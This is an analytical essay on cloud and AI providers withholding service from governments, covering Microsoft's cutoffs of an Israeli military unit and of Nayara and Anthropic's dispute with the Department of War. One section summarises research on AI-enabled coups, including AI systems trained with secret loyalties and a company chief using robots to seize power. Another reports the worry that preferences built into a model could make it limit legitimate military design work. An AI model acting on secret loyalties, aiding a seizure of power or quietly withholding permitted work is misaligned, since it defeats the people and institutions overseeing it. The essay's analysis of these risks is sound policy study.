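# When cloud and AI providers withhold service from governments

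## What it means to withhold computing or AI from a government

Governments and the companies that run refineries, power grids and other critical infrastructure rent much of their computing from a few large firms, which can usually stop providing it. Microsoft did so twice in 2025. In September it enforced its own rules against a state by disabling some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. A review had found evidence that supported parts of a Guardian report on the mass surveillance of Palestinians, and the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft does not provide technology for that purpose. Two months earlier, Microsoft had suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. It did so because the European Union had sanctioned the refiner,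 not because of how Nayara used the software, so it was applying one jurisdiction's law to a business in another. Microsoft restored the services within days, just before an Indian court was due to hear Nayara's complaint, as Theodore Christakis (2025) recounts in *When Governments Pull the Plug*.

Both count as withholding, which covers refusing, ending, slowing or narrowing a service that a customer has or seeks. Some people see this power as a check on governments that abuse technology, while others see its use as an abuse of power by a company or the state that commands it. Much depends on what the customer has bought and how hard it is to replace.

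### What governments buy, and from whom

The basic product is cloud computing. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, defines it as on-demand access to shared computing resources, so that customers need not own the hardware and software. One layer provides raw processing, storage and networking, and another provides tools for building and running applications. On top of these are finished programs such as email, which is what Nayara lost.

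A government can use an AI model as a hosted service, which runs on machines the provider controls. Officials send documents or questions over a network and get answers back. Alternatively, the provider can hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the government can run them on its own hardware, perhaps on an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks. The provider can shut down a hosted model remotely, but not one on an air-gapped system. The government still needs updates and support for an air-gapped system, though. Christakis lists updates, security monitoring and digital certificates among the things that still cross borders even when a country builds its own isolated systems.

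Three American companies sell most of the world's cloud computing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of a $168 billion global market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and China's Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with 2%. The three leaders' combined 61% is slightly less than the 63% that *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) reported for a year earlier. AI is part of the reason the newcomers got in. AI-specific services now make up about a third of the market, according to *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (TelecomTV, 2026).

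A supplier's share of global revenue is only a rough guide to how much any one government depends on it. Christakis puts the three companies' share in Europe above 72%. A ministry that keeps all its records with a firm holding 4% of the world market depends on that firm completely.

The CMA gives mostly financial reasons for the small number of suppliers. A newcomer has to pay for data centres, networks and servers before it earns anything, and it cannot recover most of that spending if it fails. Larger providers have lower average costs. Customers also prefer a supplier with a wide range of services, which favours firms that already offer one. Microsoft and AWS have earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which would have attracted more rivals if the market were easy to enter. The three leading providers are also strong in the specialised computing that AI requires, and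 they have partnerships with model developers. A government that buys a developer's model through one of these clouds therefore depends on two companies, either of which could withdraw service.

### Four acts that look alike

The mildest form of withholding is a refusal to sell. Smith claimed this freedom in his memo to employees, writing that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. A refusal doesn't stop anything a government already runs, and it leaves the government free to go to another seller before it has built anything on the service.

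A provider can also sell the service but restrict its use through a usage policy, the contract terms that say what a customer may not do. The opposite arrangement is an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for every purpose the law permits. In August 2025, while the Israeli matter was still an allegation, Microsoft (2025) stated that its standard terms prohibited the storage of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. By Smith's account, the company had insisted on that principle for more than two decades. Such a limit restrains a customer only to the extent that somebody can find out about a breach. Microsoft does not read customers' content when it investigates a possible breach, so its reviewers worked from the company's own financial records, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not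 have obtained.

A cutoff ends a service that is already in use. The customer has put data into it, trained staff on it and built procedures around it, so the loss is much larger than the price of the subscription. After Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, the company complained that it could not reach its own data, or tools for which it held fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). A cutoff can be partial. A provider can also take the milder step of throttling the service, which reduces its speed, volume or quality without ending it.

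Finally, a provider may withhold service because another state's law requires it to. That state is normally the provider's home state, meaning one whose law and orders bind it, though a multinational company can have several. Microsoft is American, but EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries and staff. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft to cut off Nayara. EU rules forbid making "economic resources" available to a company on the sanctions list, and official guidance counts services among those resources. Christakis thinks Microsoft most likely suspended service first to avoid a violation while it worked out what the law allowed. Nayara said, according to S&P Global, that the decision rested solely on "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Both accounts can be true, because a company that obeys a vague law still chooses how cautiously to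 read it.

An employee locked out of her email cannot tell whether a company enforced its terms or a foreign government changed its sanctions list. Her employer needs to know, because the remedy differs. It can bargain with a company that is enforcing its own policy, but a company obeying foreign law may have little to offer, so the employer may do better to talk to the foreign government.

### Three motives

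Providers may withhold to prevent harm, to make money or to apply political pressure, and what counts as success varies accordingly.

A company that wants to prevent harm may aim only to keep its product out of the harmful activity, in which case it succeeds once the product is out, whatever the customer does next. On the day of Microsoft's announcement, The Guardian reported that the Israeli intelligence unit planned to move some of its phone-call databases to AWS (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services*, 2025). If the unit did so, the surveillance could continue even though Microsoft had kept its own rule.

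Political pressure is harder to make work, because it succeeds only if the customer changes its conduct. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives the example of the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain had sent troops to the Suez Canal, speculators were attacking the pound, and the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves. Britain then withdrew its troops. Unlike a company, the United States government had a foreign policy to advance and did not need to earn a profit from the pound.

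Withholding for commercial advantage is more ordinary. The CMA found that Microsoft keeps some software products from AWS and Google, and that it can charge those rivals more for some others than it charges its own cloud customers. This steers customers towards Microsoft's cloud, which benefits Microsoft whether or not anyone changes a policy or stops a war.

Real decisions mix these motives, and outsiders can rarely separate them. In his memo, Smith called privacy a fundamental right and in the same passage mentioned its business value. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. SiliconANGLE quoted the analysts Holger Mueller, who could not tell whether ethics, privacy or public relations lay behind the decision, and Rob Enderle, who thought Microsoft and others were doing the minimum to avoid boycotts and sanctions. In the Nayara case, the EU had a political purpose, to reduce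 Russia's oil revenue, while Microsoft, as far as the public record shows, wanted to stay within the law.

### Lock-in and the hold-up problem

Customers are vulnerable to a provider withholding service largely because they cannot switch quickly. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year. Lock-in, the cost and delay that keep a customer with its current provider, has several sources. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out. Their services also have different features and interfaces, so engineers must rewrite software built for one cloud before it runs on another, and staff must learn the new system.

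Some of the obstacles to switching providers are easing. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days. The regulator also expects AI coding agents to somewhat reduce the engineering work, but says it is not yet clear whether customers will switch more often. The length of the fee waiver also suggests that large customers are expected to need more than a week to move.

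Economists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1970s, mostly between factories and their suppliers. Oliver Williamson, a founder of transaction cost economics, argued that the interesting problems in a contract often start after it is signed. In his Nobel lecture, he described the field as the study of how the parties govern their relationship from then on. He called the change that comes with signing the "fundamental transformation". Oliver Hart, another Nobel laureate, explained the idea to UBS using the example of a coal mine. The mine cannot move, and many power companies could build a plant beside it, so at first the companies compete. Once one of them has built there, the mine and the plant depend mainly on each other.

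*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes the hold-up problem, which can arise when a firm invests in something that is worth far more with one particular partner than with anybody else. Klein, Crawford and Alchian call the difference between the investment's value in that use and its value in the next best one an appropriable quasi-rent. The partner can threaten to walk away unless it gets a share of that difference, up to nearly all of it, because the investor would still be slightly better off agreeing than starting again. A ministry that has moved its records and trained its staff on one cloud has made such an investment. The provider could demand a higher price or a change in what the ministry does.

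Hold-up can also work against the provider. According to The Guardian's sources, the Israeli unit had a customised and segregated area within Microsoft's cloud. A provider that builds something like that for one government may have no other buyer for it, which gives the government leverage when the contract comes up for renewal.

### When a threat works

Leverage is the power to change another party's conduct by threatening a loss that it cannot quickly replace. Clayton and colleagues start from a simple condition: the target of a threat gives in only if refusing would leave it worse off. They call this the participation constraint, and it puts a ceiling on what anybody can demand. In their model a powerful country threatens to stop selling certain goods to a smaller one, and the smaller country's loss is

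loss = β / (σ − 1) × log(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the threatened goods, σ measures how easily it can substitute other goods for them, and β reflects how output grows with inputs. If Ω stays the same and σ rises from 2 to 5, the loss falls to a quarter. The formula holds only for σ above 1. At or below 1, losing a single input stops production, however little that input cost. A government that loses its cloud is probably close to this case in the first week, and σ rises as it finds replacements, so for computing, time matters more than the share of the budget.

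That suggests a rougher test for a cutoff. The threat works if

daily loss × days needed to replace the service > cost of giving in

A hypothetical ministry would lose $2 million for every day without its cloud and would need 90 days to move to another provider, so a cutoff would cost it $180 million. If the provider demands a policy change that the ministry would pay up to $100 million to avoid, giving in is cheaper and the threat works. If the ministry has a standby supplier that could take over in 10 days, a cutoff would cost $20 million and the threat fails. The break-even point is 50 days. The provider, its technology and its demand are the same in both cases, and only the time the ministry needs to switch is different.

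The test is weakest on what a government would lose by giving in. A government may value a military operation, or its freedom from a company's instructions, far above the losses from any outage. It may also fear that one concession will invite further demands. On the other side of the inequality, a daily dollar figure is a poor measure of the damage from an outage at a hospital or in an air-defence system.

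The threat must also be believable, which requires that the provider can bear its own losses. The provider gives up the contract, may frighten other customers, and may face retaliation from the government. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country which threatens many targets over time has a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, since backing down once would embolden the rest. A cloud company that cuts off one customer proves its resolve to that customer, but it also shows all the others that their service is conditional. Microsoft kept its own loss small in Israel by disabling a limited set of services to one unit. Campaigners cited by SiliconANGLE said that the vast majority of the military contract remained in place. Such a narrow cutoff is easier for the provider to bear but puts less pressure on the government. Smith's memo also gave no condition for restoring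 the unit's services, so the Israeli government had nothing to bargain over.

When a company withholds service on its own, the government it cuts off can also turn to competitors. A state that commands several companies can prevent this by ordering them all to withhold service, and AWS, Microsoft and Google are all based in the United States. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton et al., 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. In the invented example, a home-state order that also bound the standby supplier would push the replacement time from 10 days back towards 90, or beyond.

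Customers can anticipate a cutoff and prepare for it. Clayton and colleagues show that when firms expect a threat not to sell, they shift production home in advance, which weakens the threat before anyone makes it. The *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) likewise treats a target's alternatives as something that can be manipulated. Nayara, which owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, had to look for a substitute during the outage when it lost Microsoft's services, and it turned to the Indian firm Rediff, as Outlook Business reported in *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. A customer that arranges a substitute beforehand pays for capacity it may never use, but a future cutoff would disrupt it for fewer days.

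## The case for letting providers withhold service

Some people think a provider should be free to refuse certain uses of its product, even when the user is an elected government and the use is legal. They want different things. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups want Microsoft to stop services that Israel's military already uses. Anthropic wanted to keep selling its Claude models to the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, but not for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on an "any lawful use" clause. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from specified government systems or contracts. Researchers who worry about coups want both parties to such contracts to hold a veto. These positions rest on different premises,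 so a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Complicity

The human rights groups' argument is about the provider's own conduct:

1. A company that knowingly supplies the means for a serious abuse shares responsibility for it.
2. Some governments use cloud and AI services to commit serious abuses, and their providers know this or could find out.
3. Those providers should therefore stop supplying whatever contributes to the abuse.

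Microsoft has more or less accepted the first premise by publicly endorsing the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and should address risks directly linked to their business relationships. The principles are not binding law, but Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) relies on them to argue that a company selling into a conflict must check its customers more carefully than usual. The Abolitionist Law Center, an American legal group, went further in *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025). The notice, which is an accusation by campaigning lawyers and not a court's finding, told Microsoft's leaders that past and continued services to the Israeli military and government exposed the company to civil and criminal liability for aiding and abetting atrocities.

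The second premise is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch has found that Israeli authorities committed war crimes, crimes against humanity and acts of genocide, which Israel denies. Sources inside the intelligence unit told The Guardian and its partners that Israeli authorities had used the stored phone calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail or detain people in the West Bank. It is unclear how much Microsoft knew. In May 2025 a review it had commissioned found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. By September the company had evidence that the ministry was using its storage in the Netherlands, but it could not tell what the files contained without reading them.

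Human Rights Watch replies that years of reports by the UN, the media and rights organisations had given Microsoft ample reason to investigate. A company can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know something it could have found out. This standard is reasonable but awkward for a cloud provider. If Microsoft inspected its customers' data for signs of abuse, it would give up the privacy it sells to hospitals and newspapers as well as armies.

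The day after Microsoft's announcement, six groups asked it to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any service that contributed to abuses, and end the relationship in those cases. In their letter, which the digital-rights group Access Now published as *Microsoft must come clean on its role in Israel's war on Gaza*, they called on the company to "immediately end any involvement". In a later letter, Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, the groups complained that Microsoft's law firm had finished its review but Microsoft had not released the findings. Five groups were still asking for them in May 2026, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the five.

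Responsibility of this kind can justify interrupting a service in use as well as refusing future sales. A company that sold a truck last year cannot take the sale back, so for goods the argument mostly applies to the next order, but a provider supplies a hosted service again every day. If it was wrong to store the recordings in August, it was still wrong in September, regardless of the contract's dates. The complicity argument may even be stronger for a service in use than for a future sale, since the provider can only guess how a new customer will behave.

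This argument does not extend to everything else the customer buys. Suppose a provider shut down a government's hospital records system to press it over surveillance. The system had contributed nothing to the surveillance, and the provider would share responsibility for any resulting harm to patients. Smith stayed within this limit by disabling specified subscriptions while continuing Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Amnesty International (2025) went further, asking companies to suspend all sales to Israel "contributing or directly linked" to international crimes. How much that covers depends on whether an army's email or logistics software counts as a contribution.

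A customer can move its data to a competitor, so stopping the surveillance itself requires other providers to refuse too. Amnesty addressed its demand to other cloud companies as well. EFF wrote to Google and Amazon about their own commitments, and neither gave a substantive reply.

### What the developer knows about its model

Anthropic's argument about weapons would apply even if the government's aims were entirely good. Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, set it out on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He doesn't object to them in principle, and thinks they may prove critical to national defence. But he argues that today's most capable AI systems are too unreliable for the job, that their errors would endanger soldiers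 and civilians, and that a company should not knowingly supply a product for a use in which it is dangerous. He concludes that Anthropic should exclude this use for now. He says that the company offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department did not accept.

A developer knows things about a model that a buyer doesn't, because it trained the model and has seen it fail in many settings, but its knowledge has gaps. Anthropic told the court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its challenge to the supply chain designation, that it cannot directly see how the department uses Claude in operations, and that the government runs its own tests on every model before deploying it. Anthropic was arguing that it could not sabotage an operation, but the same facts suggest that the department might know more than Anthropic about how a model would perform inside a particular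 weapon, with that weapon's sensors and crew. Amodei's statement gives no error rates or test results, so outsiders have to take his judgment on trust. That judgment also needs to be revisited with each new model, because a judgment about the systems of February 2026 may not hold for later ones.

The argument is weaker still when Anthropic extends it to surveillance. In its brief, Anthropic calls Claude "not safe" for either of the excluded uses. It says Claude might make a fatal mistake if used in weapons. Its objection to mass surveillance is that Claude would do the job too well, because current law does not account for what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans. Anthropic's engineers can measure how often a model misidentifies a vehicle, but this gives them no special authority on how much privacy citizens should give up for security.

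Anthropic makes policy judgments about its customers. Amodei writes that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Companies routinely choose their customers on such grounds, but in doing so they are acting on their political views, and a government has no more reason to defer to those views than to anyone else's.

Concern about reliability can be a reason to keep a service running once it is in use. Withdrawing a model in the middle of an operation could cause the kind of accident that the reliability argument is supposed to prevent. Amodei seems to accept this. He promised a smooth handover if the department chose another supplier, and said that Claude would stay available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as required and that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. So Anthropic uses the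 argument to exclude a use in advance. The argument would justify interrupting a service only if the developer found a dangerous fault in a model already in use, much as a carmaker recalls a car.

### Uses that are legal only because the law is old

Amodei has a separate argument for the surveillance exclusion. He accepts that some of what he wants to exclude may be legal, but says this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

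1. American agencies may buy personal data that they would need a warrant to collect themselves.
2. The work of making sense of that data used to limit what an agency could learn from it, and AI removes most of the work.
3. Until lawmakers respond, "any lawful use" will therefore permit surveillance far more intrusive than they had in mind when they wrote the rules.
4. In the meantime, a supplier may hold its customer to a stricter limit than the law does.

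Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), supplied evidence for the first two premises in a brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of War, acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff need only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and follow any of those phones to the other places it has been. The company X-Mode collected location data through code in ordinary apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, and sold the data to military customers. The office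 that oversees US intelligence has observed that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices.

A purchased file of phone movements may not contain any names. A few location points are almost always enough to identify someone, as a federal appeals court noted in a case that ACLU and CDT cite, but an analyst would need a great deal of time to identify the owners of thousands of phones. AI can match the names far faster and add each person's web browsing and social media posts. ACLU and CDT write that files that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months now take moments. That is an advocate's estimate, though it is hard to dispute that AI makes the work faster. The two groups call the department's promise to keep to lawful uses "cold comfort".

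The third premise is the most doubtful. Lawmakers have known about these purchases for years, and Amodei himself mentions bipartisan opposition to them in Congress. The purchases may still be legal because Congress is slow, or because there is no majority for a ban. A supplier's limit fills a gap for a while if Congress is merely slow, but if Congress has considered a ban and doesn't want one, critics can fairly object that an unelected supplier is overruling it.

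In their brief, the ACLU and CDT draw a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's supporters might like. They praise the company's push for strict limits, defend its right to speak out, and object that the department punished it instead of declining the deal. They do not address autonomous weapons or argue that a supplier should be able to cut off a service. A reader could accept every fact in the brief and conclude that Congress should ban the purchases.

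Smith says Microsoft applies its rule against mass surveillance in every country, and his statement contains no exception for surveillance that local law permits. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, since it protects Americans and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. That narrower scope makes sense if the problem is a gap in the protection American law gives Americans, but it makes less sense if the problem is how AI-driven surveillance affects the people being watched, because a record of someone's movements reveals as much about a Palestinian as about an American.

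The gap-in-law argument works best for limits that the customer knows about when it signs. Anthropic says its restrictions applied from when the department began using its government models. If a provider discovered a gap in the law halfway through a contract and demanded new terms from a ministry that could no longer leave, it would be exploiting the hold-up problem, however good its reasons.

### Many hands

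The last argument is about power more than privacy or safety. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and either can refuse. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

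Sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence. In one scenario, a government facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots follow illegal orders. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. A leader could also use cheap AI labour to enforce the law selectively against opponents, using legal powers that governments often leave unused for lack of staff. There would be fewer officials to refuse or to tell a journalist.

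If AI replaces the people who could refuse illegal orders, somebody else must be able to refuse them. Suppliers are an obvious candidate, since a government that buys AI cannot change the contract on its own. Forethought therefore recommends terms of service that restrict government use, and contracts that let either party veto particularly dangerous deployments. It also recommends that developers train models to refuse illegal orders. This training would matter most on an air-gapped system, which the supplier cannot reach after delivery. But it is difficult to decide what the model should refuse, because courts and presidents may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and a model that refuses too readily gives its owners a reason to remove the restriction.

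All this assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, with systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders consider such AI plausible within five or ten years. That is a good reason to write vetoes into contracts early, before a government depends on the technology, but a much weaker reason to cut off a ministry that uses a model to summarise documents.

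The more serious difficulty is that company leaders could misuse the same control. A veto for suppliers protects against a president who wants to stage a coup, but not against a supplier who wants to stage one. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the person most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that they covertly serve one person. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal too, and the company might eventually sell those systems to the army. In another scenario, a government tries to break up a dominant AI company, and the company's chief executive has its robots build a drone force and seizes power.

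A few companies are also a weaker check on a government than an army of individuals. Soldiers can restrain their commanders partly because thousands of them decide for themselves whether to obey. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and a government might pressure all of them. Forethought's partial remedy is for militaries to use AI systems from several independent developers, so that no single developer can subvert all the systems. Each company would have less leverage in an ordinary dispute, but a would-be dictator would need enough of them to cooperate.

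Of the four arguments, this one most clearly supports interrupting a service in use, because refusing to renew the contract would be too late to stop a coup. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, under human control, but leaves open who should hold it. Giving the company sole control would let its chief executive disarm the country. The switch would also be useless against a coup led by the head of state if only the head of state could use it. Forethought proposes that orders to large groups of such weapons require approval from several people, and that a court could possibly veto unlawful ones. A similar arrangement could govern the switch.

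## The case against a private veto over government

Opponents of a private veto do not want a company to be able to cut off a government's service, and they object to contract terms that could have the same effect. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side when Anthropic challenged its designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In the brief, which its chief legal officer summarises in O'Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, AFPI argues that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war to the US government, and that decisions about fighting belong to officials who are accountable under the Constitution. The Department of War says much the same. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery,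 and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence contractor Anduril, independently reached similar conclusions.

Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems (Fox News, 2026). The dispute is therefore mainly over usage policies and cutoffs rather than refusals to sell.

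### Accountability to voters

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson asks what standard should decide which uses of AI are allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. The military answers to a President chosen by voters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected, so if he decides how the military may use AI, citizens who dislike his decision cannot vote him out.

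This objection holds even if Amodei decides well. Thompson shares much of Amodei's worry that AI makes surveillance too easy, but wants to address it with new laws and stronger oversight. In his view, people who cheer an unelected executive for settling the matter himself are heading toward something more despotic.

Executives are supposed to answer to owners instead, but at Anthropic even that accountability is limited. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), one share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, and a trust that owns no equity elects four of the seven directors. People who bought the stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026 never had a vote on its fight with the Pentagon. The founders chose this structure to protect the company's mission, which partly addresses Thayer's complaint that "profit-seeking corporations"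 should not define the terms of war. But the structure also strengthens the complaint about accountability, because Anthropic's leaders answer to fewer people than most executives do.

One reply is that a supplier's refusal leaves the government's decision intact, because the government can buy elsewhere. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein says in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract. When Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March, she noted that her order left the department free to switch to other AI providers. On this view, Amodei's control over what Anthropic sells doesn't stop elected officials from deciding what the army does.

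The reply that a company's refusal is not a veto holds only if the military can use another supplier. In March, The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* described Claude as the only custom AI platform deeply integrated into classified US defence networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, said that removing it was not like deleting Outlook from a desktop, and the department planned a six-month transition. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September he had confirmed that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had left Anthropic. The reply was therefore weak in March but fairly strong by September. During those six months, a company could have limited what an elected government was able to do.

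Another reply is that the accountability argument assumes Congress and the courts restrain the executive, since voters control the military largely through them. Gruber (2026), a technology writer answering Thompson, observed that Congress was absent from the affair. Congress has not even approved the name "Department of War", though only it can change the department's legal name.

One of Thompson's own examples is awkward for his argument. The National Security Agency is part of the department, and the Snowden revelations showed that it could interpret the law aggressively and creatively. Thompson writes that one might have hoped the telecom companies would take a stand as Anthropic did. If they had, unelected executives would have been restricting something the government considered lawful, which is what he objects to Amodei doing.

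Decisions meant for elected officials can in practice be made in secret by an agency's lawyers. A supplier's refusal then overrides very little democratic control, although weak oversight does not give Amodei a mandate. This argument for allowing refusals is therefore strongest for secret surveillance, where neither voters nor the people being watched know enough to object. It is weaker for autonomous weapons, because Congress has to fund them.

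Michael also objects to how Anthropic trains Claude. The company uses a "constitution", a document setting out the values and principles it wants the model to have, and Michael called this an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws", as Fortune (2026) reported. Switching suppliers does little to address this, because every developer trains some values into its models. A government that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI gets the values OpenAI chose, and would have to train its own model to choose them itself.

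### Reliability in an operation

In AFPI's second argument, Thayer says that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it has no intention of sabotage. Halfway through an operation planned around an AI system, for example, the supplier might sincerely conclude that this use breaks the contract. Soldiers would then have to wait because the system had stopped or lawyers were arguing. Even if the supplier never objects, the commander has to prepare for that possibility by keeping a fallback ready or not relying on the system at all.

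Two conversations fed this worry. In December 2025, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that the answer outraged him. Then, after US forces seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a data analytics firm through which the government used Claude. According to a senior defence official, the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, describes how defence leaders became alarmed, before Anthropic had withdrawn anything, when they realised that it had become indispensable and that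 they might lose access.

Defenders of usage policies answer that a limit agreed in advance differs from a veto during an operation. If the contract excludes fully autonomous weapons, the commander knows beforehand that he needs something else for that job. Michael says he tried this approach for three months, putting scenarios to Anthropic, which offered exceptions for the missile attack and for a drone swarm. He told The Republic he concluded that exceptions don't work because he could not predict everything the department might use AI for over the next 20 years.

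That objection is a good one against a contract that forbids military uses in general and then permits some, but it is much weaker against a contract that permits everything except two named uses, since nobody then has to foresee the permitted ones. The two sides disagree about which kind Anthropic wanted. Amodei says there were always only two exclusions. But Michael told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the terms of service also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said a supplier with such terms is "definitely" a risk to the department's supply chain, because that chain is full of weapons developers. He added that a federal appeals court had confirmed this. That is true of one of the department's two designations, but a district judge had ruled the other unlawful.

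Michael may have been describing older or more general terms than Amodei was. The military reportedly used Claude during strikes on Iran, and Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets. Those uses are hard to reconcile with a strictly enforced ban on battlefield management.

In a post that Thompson quotes, Luckey raises a harder problem, which is that somebody has to decide what "autonomous" and "defensive" mean. He asks whether defending an asset during an offensive action counts as defence. If the supplier interprets the contract while the operation is under way, it regains its veto. The parties could instead agree that the department's reading prevails until the operation is over, and that a court or an arbitrator rules on it afterwards. The supplier could no longer stop a breach as it happened, but it would still have a remedy. Limits agreed in advance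 answer most of the reliability argument if the contract includes such a term, but otherwise they answer it only where their meaning is clear.

The department seems willing to accept some written limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is the company's own description, and it leaves open who interprets the terms. But the list covers both of Anthropic's exclusions, so if it is accurate, the exclusions alone can't be what made Anthropic too unreliable to use. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account,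 the limits would have restricted the department little at the time, and it was protecting its freedom to decide later. Parnell wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "we will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

When a commander's system stops, the freedom to buy elsewhere helps only if the department has already arranged a second supplier. Michael seems to have drawn this lesson. In May 2026 he called it irresponsible to rely on a single partner, and the department made deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and others, as Jain (2026) reported in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*.

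Michael has also argued that Claude might do its work badly. In Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'*, he warns that policy preferences "baked into the model" could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour. This could happen if a contractor used Claude for design work and those preferences limited the model's help. A supplier's contract terms are poor evidence of how well its model designs armour, but the department could test this directly by giving several models the same engineering tasks.

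The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had drawn a similar distinction before AFPI filed its brief. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) say the department's power over its supply chain deserves serious respect, but Congress defined supply chain risk in technical, operational terms. AFPI would let the government treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns. By that standard, almost any supplier with a usage policy, including OpenAI, would be a risk.

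### Good causes and bad ones

A provider that can refuse to support surveillance can use the same technical means to withhold service in order to raise its price or hurt a party it dislikes.

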